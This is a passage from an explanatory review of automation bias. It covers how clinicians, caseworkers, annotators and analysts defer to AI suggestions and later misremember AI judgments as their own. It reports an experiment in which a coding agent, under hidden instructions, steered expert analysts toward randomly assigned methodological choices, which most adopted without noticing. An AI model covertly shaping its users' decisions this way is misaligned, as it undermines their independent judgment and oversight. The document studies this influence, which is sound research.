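| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on those cases could not tell which of them could catch a wrong suggestion.

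These figures don't show how often radiologists go wrong in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated and that the ten correct suggestions at the start were meant to make it credible. The table also compares different mammograms, rather than the same ones with and without advice, so the radiologists might have made some of the errors anyway.

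*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* made the cleaner comparison, because its nine readers looked at the same brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm. On scans with such false findings, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Experience seems to offer some protection, but both studies had too few very experienced readers to show how much.

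### Looking less

A displayed score can anchor a reviewer who has examined everything, and it may also lead her to examine less. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on self-diagnosis with AI, describes confirmation bias as affecting how people search for evidence as well as how they interpret and remember it. Mammography provides the most direct evidence about search because researchers can track where radiologists look.

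In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from Britain's breast screening program to read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, the readers read the same mammograms with a commercial AI system that marks suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without AI but only 39% with it, even though the readers had a median of 14 years' experience. These misses with AI were omission errors, since the system had not flagged the cancers.

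The readers also paused on the image slightly less often when the AI had missed a cancer, at 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. The researchers interpret this as reduced search effort, and add that correct AI suggestions didn't change how readers searched (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

The change in gaze was very small, however. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a mammogram with no marks, and over that time the difference amounts to less than one fixation. That seems too little to explain a fall of 32 percentage points. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and judged it harmless because it had no mark beside it. This would be closer to "looking-but-not-seeing" than to a failure to search.

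Readers coped better with the system's false alarms. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, they correctly found no cancer 39% of the time with AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie describes one mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly flagged without AI. Only two flagged it with AI, although the system had marked three regions, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured readers.

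The same narrowing of attention can be useful. A 2025 study tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reports that they detected cancer more accurately with AI and spent more time on the regions that contained it. They also spent less time on the rest of the breast, which the study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), describes as a more efficient search. But if the AI marks the wrong place, the radiologist spends less time looking where the cancer is.

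Outside medicine, the evidence on search relies more on self-reports. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants saw an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and an explanation, and could also consult evidence. They agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence and 64% when they hadn't. When they hadn't, they most often relied on the AI's explanation. But participants chose when to consult the evidence, and those who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to do so.

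*What's the Difference?* cites an experiment that controlled how long participants had for each decision. Those given 25 seconds disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than those given ten. A teacher who rejects few AI-generated marks may not have had time to find a reason to reject more.

### Outcomes that don't correct the label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether people discover from experience that a system is wrong, in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally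 badly, in both groups.

In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "high sensitivity" group and 51 for the other.

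It is easy to see how the label could have survived. Because physicians treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others:

$$0.89 \times 0.70 + 0.11 \times 0.20 \approx 0.65 \qquad 0.56 \times 0.70 + 0.44 \times 0.20 \approx 0.48$$

A physician who noticed only that one group did better would conclude that the AI was right, even though her own treatment decisions had produced the difference. To discover the error, she would have had to compare the two groups separately among treated and untreated patients. But the average physician left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so she had little to compare.

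The drug in the second experiment did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for patients the AI had labeled "high sensitivity" and 47.2 for the others, when the right answer was 0 for both. Most of that error probably had little to do with AI, because people often credit a useless treatment when many patients recover anyway, and the physicians overrated the drug even for patients the AI had classified as having low sensitivity. The gap of about 20 points between the groups is a better measure of the label's effect.

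The experiments cannot show that the label worked because it came from an AI, since no physicians saw the same labels from a human source. In 2025, Vinas and colleagues found a similar pattern among the general public with labels they did not describe as AI-based. In the first of the new experiments, physicians' opinions of AI made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug.

Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been reasonable. The disease was new to the physicians, who are trained to respect established classification systems, and nothing suggested that this system was experimental. But they argue that the recovery rates should at least have corrected the physicians' opinion of the drug. Both points seem right. A physician had good reason to trust the labels at first, but after 60 patients she had enough evidence to doubt them, or would have had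 if she had treated the two groups more evenly.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't judge a case can say so instead of accepting or changing the rating. A teacher, for example, could return an essay as incomplete or ask a colleague to mark it. A displayed score makes this seem unnecessary because there is already an answer.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this effect in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that the AI model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

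In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the model declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment with stored wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, people without AI gave the right answer 27.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% for people with access to it. So the advice must have replaced some correct answers, as well as supplying answers to questions people would otherwise have declined. One experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

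Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants won ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. Payment did not cut their confidence or willingness to answer by about half, and with AI available, they still declined at most 8% of questions. Payment raised accuracy from 7–11% to 14–17%, and participants asked for the AI's advice less often when they had the choice.

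In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a suggested mark does. Without payment, people declined to answer 1% of questions when they saw it and 35% when they didn't. The effect therefore doesn't depend on people choosing to consult an AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the effect can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the AI was usually wrong, but participants didn't know this. Someone who believes an AI is right about films three times in four has no reason to decline to answer, even when money is at stake. The experiments show that people greatly overestimated the AI's accuracy on these questions, and that having an answer stopped them from noticing that they didn't know it themselves. They don't show whether people would be just as unwilling to say "I don't know" after learning how often the AI fails.

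### When giving way is the right decision

All of these experiments included wrong advice, and most included far more of it than a good system would give. Whether a reviewer should defer depends on how often the system is right compared with her. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an essay passes. Suppose that the teacher is right 80% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 essays, the expected results are:

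| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Teacher wrong** | 18 | 2 |

The teacher and the system disagree on 26 essays, and the system is right on 18 of those, or about 69%. If the teacher always follows her own judgment, 80 essays get the right result. If she always defers to the system, 90 do. If she could choose the right side in every disagreement, 98 would, leaving only the two essays that both got wrong.

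Yielding is therefore justified if these success rates are her only evidence of who is right. In every 100 essays, she will give up eight correct judgments but correct 18 errors. A commission error can result from a good policy, so counting such errors can't establish automation bias unless one also counts the errors the system helped to correct.

The AI's advice moved 29 of the pathologists' judgments to the correct side of the 25% line and 38 to the wrong side. Yet with the advice, their estimates were closer to the true percentage on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without a countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

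Other reviewers have become more accurate with help from an AI that was often wrong. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma*, 45 ophthalmologists graded 120 photographs of the eye for glaucoma. On their own, they got 48.4% right. With AI at least a week later, they got 59.6% right, although the researchers had made 30% of the AI's judgments wrong. Practice may account for some of the gain. Trainees improved more than experts, perhaps because they had more to gain from the advice.

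If the teacher is instead right 95% of the time, the same system is right in only about 32% of their disagreements, and always yielding to it would lower her accuracy to 90%. Roy and colleagues summarize research on older software for detecting breast cancer that found a similar split between weaker and stronger readers. The software raised the share of cancers found by the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six most discriminating, a difference that an average across all readers would have hidden.

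AI advice can help readers who would otherwise miss many cancers and still lead experienced readers to overlook cancers the AI misses. This may explain why studies of the same technology seem to conflict. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, notes that a week after the eye-tracking results, the same journal published a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of specialists.

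A reviewer contributes most when she makes different mistakes from the system, but in practice the two often find the same cases hard, so their errors are not independent. In the extreme case, the teacher misgrades every essay that the system misgrades, plus ten more. The system would then be right in every disagreement, and even choosing correctly between the two every time could not raise the result above 90%.

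The teacher in the original example would be right in 69% of disagreements if she always deferred to the system, and in 31% if she always kept her own view. To do better than 69%, she needs some evidence about when to override the system. Suppose she notices that the first page on the screen ends mid-sentence, and that among their disagreements this happens five times as often when the system is wrong as when it is right. The odds in the system's favor were 18 to 8 and are now 18 to 40. The system therefore has only about a 31% chance of being right, and she should trust her own reading.

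A reviewer with nothing else to go on can reasonably follow a system that has a good record on similar essays. Her reliance becomes automation bias if the system has no such record, or if she ignores evidence about the essay in front of her that outweighs the record. Her approval of the system's rating alone doesn't show whether she was biased.

Anchoring also makes the teacher's agreement with the system weaker evidence that the answer is right, which these success rates don't show. If the two reach their answers separately and agree, they are right 97% of the time (72 out of 74). If she adopts the system's answer, they always agree but are right 90% of the time. Anyone who then treats her approval as a second opinion will be more confident than they should be, which is one argument for having her judge before she sees the score.

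### When workers resisted wrong scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, deferred to a risk score less than much of this research would suggest. They answer a hotline and decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to "screen in" for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool estimated a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it also marked the case as a "mandatory" screen-in, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

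The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros for data such as a family's past contact with public services, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers screened in 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Among the screened-in cases in that range, investigators later offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers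 had recognized real need, and hadn't just happened to agree with the corrected formula.

They hadn't ignored the tool either. Before they had it, they screened in 58% of the cases that a correctly working version would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards, they screened in 71%.

The hotline workers had two kinds of information that the displayed score left out. They heard the call itself, in which someone might describe an injury or an empty kitchen, while the score used only administrative records. They could also open those records and see the correct history where the tool had counted zero. A radiologist usually looks at the same image as the AI, so an image that is hard for one may be hard for the other. The teacher with the complete paper copy is more like the hotline workers, as long as she reads it.

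Access to better evidence may not protect reviewers from a wrong score, since students in Skitka's flight simulator had accurate gauges and still followed wrong instructions. The workers De-Arteaga and colleagues studied also had practice using their evidence, because they had made these decisions before the tool arrived. The score wasn't meant to decide a case by itself, since a recent investigation or the details of the call could outweigh it. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't vary these conditions to see which ones mattered. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, and workers still screened in more than half of the cases wrongly marked as mandatory.

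De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well as those hired before it. Someone who has never assessed a call without a score may know where the records are but have little practice reading them.

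## When a machine's judgment is recorded as a person's own

Suppose the marking system explains the history essay's 5 out of 10 with the comment "good knowledge of events, but the argument never reaches a conclusion". The conclusion is on the page that the scanner missed. The teacher finds the comment reasonable and approves the mark. When the parents ask about the mark in the spring, she tells them that the argument never reached a conclusion. The school's file now records the mark and the reason under her name, and she may sincerely believe that both were her own judgment.

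A source label on the marking screen would not have prevented this, because she knew at the time that a machine had produced the mark. She did not mention the machine later, when she explained the decision. Anyone who wants to know how a decision was made usually has to rely on such explanations, and recent experiments suggest that they often leave out the machine's part, even when nobody means to hide it.

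### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In October 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on professionals who work with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as writing and running code. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The full paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tests that assumption on questions with more than one defensible answer.

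In one study, researchers asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what, to analyze data for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it, and would extend it if productivity rose by about 3 to 4%. It hadn't defined productivity or said whose productivity it meant. Each analyst therefore had to make four decisions before making a recommendation, with help from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

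| Decision | One option | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how much members and non-members of the service changed over time | Compare the two groups directly and adjust for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Only those that enrolled | The cooperative's full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |

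A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. But each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to push it past the board's threshold, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

A coin flip for each analyst and decision set which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to raise its preference when the decision came up and make the best honest case for it. It could not lie or invent data, and it could drop that preference if the data clearly pointed the other way. A fifth coin flip set whether it would favor extending the service or ending it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

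With most evidence on this subject, an observer can't tell whether an expert who agrees with an AI was persuaded by it or whether both recognized the better option. The coin flips solve this problem by making the agent's preference random, so an analyst who ignored the agent would match its preference only about half the time.

About 86% of the analysts chose an option when their agent favored it, and about 14% chose it when their agent favored the alternative. The difference of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 60 to 83) is the effect of the agent's preference. If nobody reacted against the advice, roughly 72 of every 100 decisions would have changed if the coin had landed the other way. 新智元 reports that agreement ranged from 81% on which farms to cover to 92% on what to measure, so the result did not come from a single easy decision.

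### Filling a gap or changing a mind

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, notes that in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39% of them the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Experiments that calculate weight on advice measure how far advice moves a person's existing estimate, but many of these analysts probably hadn't formed one.

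In 38 cases, an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. If the coin split these cases about evenly, each percentage comes from around 19 cases, so 60% is a rough figure, but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance.

新智元 retells one such case, which Tamkin described online. The analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, then asked Claude Code to build the model. It wrote the code and argued for changing two decisions in the plan. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

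The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favored extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36% when it favored ending the service. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). They also found no clear evidence that the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimates. By that stage, analysts had an estimate and the board's threshold, which left less room for judgment.

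However, the number depended on the four earlier decisions. In a further analysis, the preferences that the coin flips had assigned to the agent correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory and the group was small, so the 82% may not hold up exactly. It still shows that the weak direct effect isn't reassuring, because an analyst could independently compare an estimate with a threshold after the agent had largely determined the estimate.

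It is less clear whether this was automation bias. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance normally assumes there is a right answer. Here both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent made no error. The analysts also had some reason to defer, since a capable model's recommendation usually reflects something about the data, and none of them suspected that anyone had assigned the agent's preferences. The experiment gives much firmer evidence about misattribution. A board member who takes the choice of method for a professional's considered opinion is wrong about its source, even if the choice was good.

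Ordinary agents may have less influence than this one. KIberblick lists the limits the researchers acknowledge: they told the agent to take a side, they used a single task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject. An analyst who had worked with farming cooperatives for ten years would probably already have had an opinion on yield per hectare. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it is a reason for caution about the borderline results.

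Another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), says that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence in the study. But with 50 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups.

### What the analysts' accounts left out

After the task, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over its alternative, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

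The question behind the 15% asked for reasons, and people who give reasons don't usually say where they first heard them, so the figure shouldn't be read as concealment. A teacher explaining a 5 will describe the essay, and may not think to add that a colleague pointed out its weaknesses. The analysts hadn't forgotten their decisions either, since they recalled most of them accurately.

The 77% would also be easier to interpret alongside a figure for people who worked alone. The standard arguments for comparing changes over time appear in any textbook on the subject, so an analyst might have given them without help. That is a less plausible explanation for the answers that nearly copied the agent's wording.

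The analysts in the 52% were not plainly wrong, since they did compare the estimate with the threshold, and the agent's direct push at that point had a modest effect at most. But many of them seem to have missed how much the earlier decisions had already settled.

None of this helps someone who reads the report later. The report contains a professional's argument and signature and usually doesn't mention an agent. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Asking analysts how confident they were would not have helped a manager pick out the reports that the agent had shaped most either. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (would stake their professional reputation), analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who had resisted at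 least once averaged 73.

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". The difference affects how much weight an analyst's signature deserves. An analyst who was persuaded has examined the choice, can defend it to the board and might abandon it on hearing a better argument, while one who went along can repeat the argument but has no view about whether it is right. The analyst who typed "let use you recomendation" after 40 minutes of independent work might have been persuaded or gone along, and the final report would look the same.

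The researchers also collected reports from 11 analysts who did not use AI. Six of them made serious errors in their methods or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 took a median of 90 minutes, and those who used the agent took 65. 新智元 reports that these 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the agent prevented many mistakes and that the analysts were better off using it.

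This makes the machine's influence on the other decisions harder to notice. A supervisor who checks such a report for errors will find few and may conclude that the analyst's judgment was sound throughout. KIberblick observes that a review looking only for mistakes will miss these choices because they aren't mistaken.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

The analysts answered their questionnaire as soon as they had finished, but the teacher spoke to the parents months later, when she may have forgotten where her reason came from.

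Psychologists distinguish item memory, which is knowing that one has come across something before, from source memory, which is knowing where, when or how. A person can keep one and lose the other, as when someone remembers a joke but forgets which friend told it. According to the source monitoring framework, the leading explanation, people infer where a memory came from because the memory doesn't include a record of its origin. They base the inference on the memory's qualities, such as how much detail it holds about sights and sounds, the time and place, the feelings that went with it, and the mental effort of producing it.

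The teacher can infer that the comment was hers if she remembers struggling to put the essay's weakness into words, or that it was the system's if she remembers the typeface of the marking screen. When she remembers neither, she has to rely on cruder signs, such as how familiar the thought feels or how easily it comes to mind. A comment that she read, approved and then saw again on the school report will feel familiar even if the system wrote it.

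People usually remember material better when they produced it themselves, but producing it can make its source harder to remember when it closely resembles someone else's. In an experiment by Landau and Marsh, people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying an experimenter's sentences, and later attributed much of the material to the wrong source. Working with a chatbot mixes sources in a similar way, because its suggestions respond to what the user has just written and end up in the same document, in the same font, with the user's edits among them.

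Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well people remember whether work came from them or from a chatbot. The 184 participants each came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to deal with plastic waste in the ocean, and expressed each idea in one to three keywords. They then wrote a sentence elaborating on each of the 40 ideas. A chatbot was available for half of the problems at the idea stage and half of the ideas at the writing stage, so participants had help with only the idea, only the sentence, both, or neither.

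About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never worked on. They said whether they recognized each one and, if so, whether the idea and the sentence had come from them alone or from working with AI. They also rated their confidence.

Using AI at any stage made it harder for people to remember where an idea or sentence had come from. Compared with working without AI, the odds of correctly attributing an idea were 95% lower when the chatbot had helped with only the idea, and 86% lower when it had helped with only the sentence. The odds of correctly attributing a sentence were 65% lower with help on only the idea, and 63% lower with help on only the sentence. When people had used AI for both, they did somewhat better than the separate effects would predict, but still worse than when they hadn't used it at all.

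A drop of 95% in the odds is a smaller drop in the share of correct answers than it may appear. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. Suppose, for illustration, that people correctly attributed 90% of the ideas they had produced entirely alone, which is odds of 9 to 1. Cutting those odds by 95% gives 0.45 to 1:

$$\frac{0.45}{1 + 0.45} \approx 0.31$$

About 31% of the attributions would then be correct, which is worse than guessing. An 86% cut from the same starting point would leave about 56% correct.

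The results fit the source monitoring account. A person who wrote the sentence will remember the effort of writing it, and could easily mistake that effort for a sign that the idea was also theirs. With help at both stages or at neither, the clues all indicate the same source. The teacher's case resembles the mixed one, because the judgment came from the system but she put it in her own words when she spoke to the parents.

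Participants were less confident about work that involved AI, but they still overestimated their own accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

The experiment was a hard test of memory because participants handled 40 short ideas in one session and kept switching between working alone and with the chatbot. A teacher or lawyer, by contrast, usually remembers more about a case than three keywords. Some apparent errors may also have been fair descriptions. A participant who glanced at the chatbot's suggestions and then thought of something else had reason to call the idea their own, even though it came from a round with AI.

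Lower odds of a correct answer can come from people taking credit for a machine's work or from people attributing their own ideas to AI, so these figures don't show that the first mistake is more common. Zindulka and colleagues mention the risk that someone will disclose an original idea as AI-generated and lose credit for it. The safer conclusion is that memory is a poor basis for recording which ideas came from a person and which came from AI.

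Institutions do rely on people's memory of which work came from AI. Zindulka and colleagues point out that academic journals may ask authors to disclose AI use in manuscripts drafted before disclosure was required, and that courts may ask lawyers which parts of a document came from AI months after they filed it. An honest author could answer either question wrongly with some confidence.

### Answer keys that a model helped to write

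A teacher's false memory affects one file, but the source of judgments can be lost across a whole dataset when people produce its "human" labels by reviewing a model's suggestions. Researchers use such labels to draw conclusions about society and to measure how accurate AI systems are, so a mistake about who produced the labels carries over into those conclusions and measurements.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 online workers who made more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the work concerned 200 quotes from small-group conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic. Community organizations had drawn up 20 labels for the themes they wanted to find, such as "Family & Friends" for someone whose relatives had influenced their health decisions. Five workers read each quote and ticked every label that applied. A label counted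 as correct, or "ground truth", if at least three of the five had chosen it.

This is a common way to turn a matter of interpretation into data. The majority vote is supposed to cancel out individual quirks, which assumes that the five people judged the quote separately.

One group of workers saw only the quotes. The others also saw labels that OpenAI's GPT-4 had suggested, in one of three forms:

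- a list under the quote headed "Suggested tags:"
- the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI:"
- no list, but the suggested labels already highlighted on the form

In every version the workers could accept, reject or add whatever they liked, so a person reviewed every label.

Without suggestions, the workers' majority vote matched 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, it matched between 81% and 87% of them, depending on the form. GPT-4's labels were the same throughout, so the increase came from changes in the workers' answers.

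Labeling the suggestions "from AI" made little difference. The majority's overlap with GPT-4 stayed within that range, and workers rated the suggestions about as helpful whether or not they knew the source. This fits the earlier evidence that naming a machine as the source rarely makes people check its work more closely. It also means that telling the workers the source would not have protected whoever used the dataset afterwards.

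Highlighting GPT-4's labels in advance most clearly increased unanimity. The five workers unanimously chose 8% of the labels when they had no suggestions, and 38% when the form had already highlighted them. Workers could accept a highlighted label by doing nothing, but to reject one they had to notice a problem and act on it.

The workers who had help weren't simply rushing. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quote on average, compared with 54 for those without help, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others. They also felt more confident and better informed about the community and, like the analysts, had no sense that anything had gone wrong.

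The suggestions changed what the data appeared to show about New Yorkers. Without them, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the three personal motivations for vaccine decisions, with four quotes. With GPT-4's list on the screen, it had 19 and tied for second. A health department might plan a different campaign for people who want statistics than for people who want to see their friends again.

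### How the model's score rose

The suggestions also made the model look much more accurate. Researchers often measure a labeling system with the F1 score, which combines two questions. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low:

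$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a model labels 20 quotes "Employers", the human majority gives that label to ten, and six quotes are in both sets. Precision is 6/20, or 0.30, recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and F1 is 0.40. Now suppose the same people see the model's suggestions and accept ten more of them. The human majority now gives the label to 20 quotes, 16 of which the model also labeled. Precision and recall are both 0.80, so F1 doubles to 0.80 even though the model's labels haven't changed.

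In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 score was .47 against labels from workers who hadn't seen its suggestions and .79 against labels from those who had. The score for Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from .44 to .79 in the same comparison. On one label, about trust in community organizations, GPT-4's score rose from .28 to .82. A developer who reported the .79 could truthfully say that five people had reviewed every quote in the test.

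The workers' unaided labels weren't necessarily correct either, since the task was subjective and different workers often disagreed. With 20 boxes to consider, some workers probably missed labels they would have accepted if someone had mentioned them, and in those cases the model's suggestions improved the data. The rise from .47 to .79 may therefore partly reflect a better answer key.

That is possible, but the experiment can't show how much of the rise it explains, and a developer in the same position couldn't tell either. To find out, someone would have to judge the disputed labels without knowing which ones came from the model. The models also seem to have interpreted the quotes differently from people. Schroeder and colleagues found an F1 score of .62 between the two models' labels, well above either model's score against the unaided workers. GPT-4 scored only .20 on "Health Education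 & Support", and they suggest that it may have interpreted the category differently. If so, workers who accepted its suggestions were measuring something other than what the community organizations had asked about.

The participants were online workers with no special knowledge of the conversations, and Schroeder and colleagues say that experts, or people from the communities concerned, might resist the AI's judgment more often. The results from the 50 analysts make that less likely when an expert has not yet formed a view on the question.

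### Why five signatures can count as fewer than two

Readers usually consider a rating more reliable when several people agree on it. Researchers measure this agreement as inter-rater reliability and publish it as evidence that their labels are meaningful. Schroeder and colleagues warn that showing everyone the same suggestion automatically raises this measure. The usual statistics correct for agreement by chance but not for agreement that comes from a shared source.

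The loss of information can be calculated. Suppose *n* people rate the same thing, each person's error has variance σ² (a measure of how large the errors typically are), and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error says nothing about another's, and 1 means that everyone makes exactly the same error. The variance of their average is then:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

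Independent raters would have an average with variance σ²/*n*. The effective number of raters is the number of independent people, each as accurate as the actual ones, whose average would be equally good:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Five signatures from raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would carry about as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. Hiring more raters hardly helps, because at this correlation the effective number of independent raters stays below 2, even with a thousand people.

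A correlation of 0.5 can arise without anyone being especially deferential. Suppose five teachers mark an essay, and each teacher and the marking system are typically off by one point, independently of one another. If every teacher forms her own view and then moves halfway toward the system's mark (a weight on advice of 0.5), half of the variance in each final mark comes from the system's error, which all five share. The correlation between any two teachers' final marks is therefore exactly 0.5.

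| | Typical spread among the teachers' marks | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| Each teacher marks alone | 1.0 point | 0.45 points |
| Each moves halfway toward the system's mark | 0.5 points | 0.55 points |

The teachers' marks are now twice as close together, but their average is less accurate. A head teacher who judged the marking by its consistency would think the system had helped.

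The system's mark contains useful information in this example. Taking it into account reduces each teacher's typical error from 1 point to about 0.7. The harm comes from counting the same information five times. If the five teachers had marked alone and the school had then averaged their marks with the system's as a sixth opinion, the typical error would have been about 0.41 points, lower than in either row of the table.

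Errors that affect every case in the same way are worse still, because averaging never removes them. If the essay deserves an 8 and the system gives it a 5 because it didn't have the second page, a hundred teachers who correctly settle on an 8 and then move halfway toward the system's rating will all enter 6.5.

A school or research team that has seen only the assisted ratings can't work out the correlation, since close agreement may mean that the case was clear or that everyone followed the same suggestion. It also needs some ratings from people who didn't see the suggestion, as Schroeder and colleagues had, or some cases with a known answer. Without either, it can't tell how many independent opinions the signatures represent.

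The same arithmetic applies to people who never meet, as when two conference reviewers paste in the same model's review. Anthropic's experiment hid this problem because coin flips gave different analysts agents with different preferences. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without instructions to favor anything, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. According to IT之家, the researchers warned that many teams using one model with the same default preferences could create a "false consensus".

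Human analysts differ partly because they start from different beliefs. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses a project in which many research teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. A reanalysis found that the researchers' beliefs about the question were a major reason their estimates differed. When two AI coding agents received an anti-immigration belief in their instructions, each agent's average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

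Resistance to ideology is welcome in an analyst. But when teams disagree, readers also learn that a result depends on choices the data can't settle, and they lose that warning if every team adopts the same agent's choices. Suppose the farming cooperative's board distrusted its first report and commissioned two more from other firms. If all three analysts used an agent with the same defaults, the board would probably receive three matching recommendations, each with a different analyst's name on it and a sincere explanation of why that analyst chose the method.

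## Interface practices that keep the source visible

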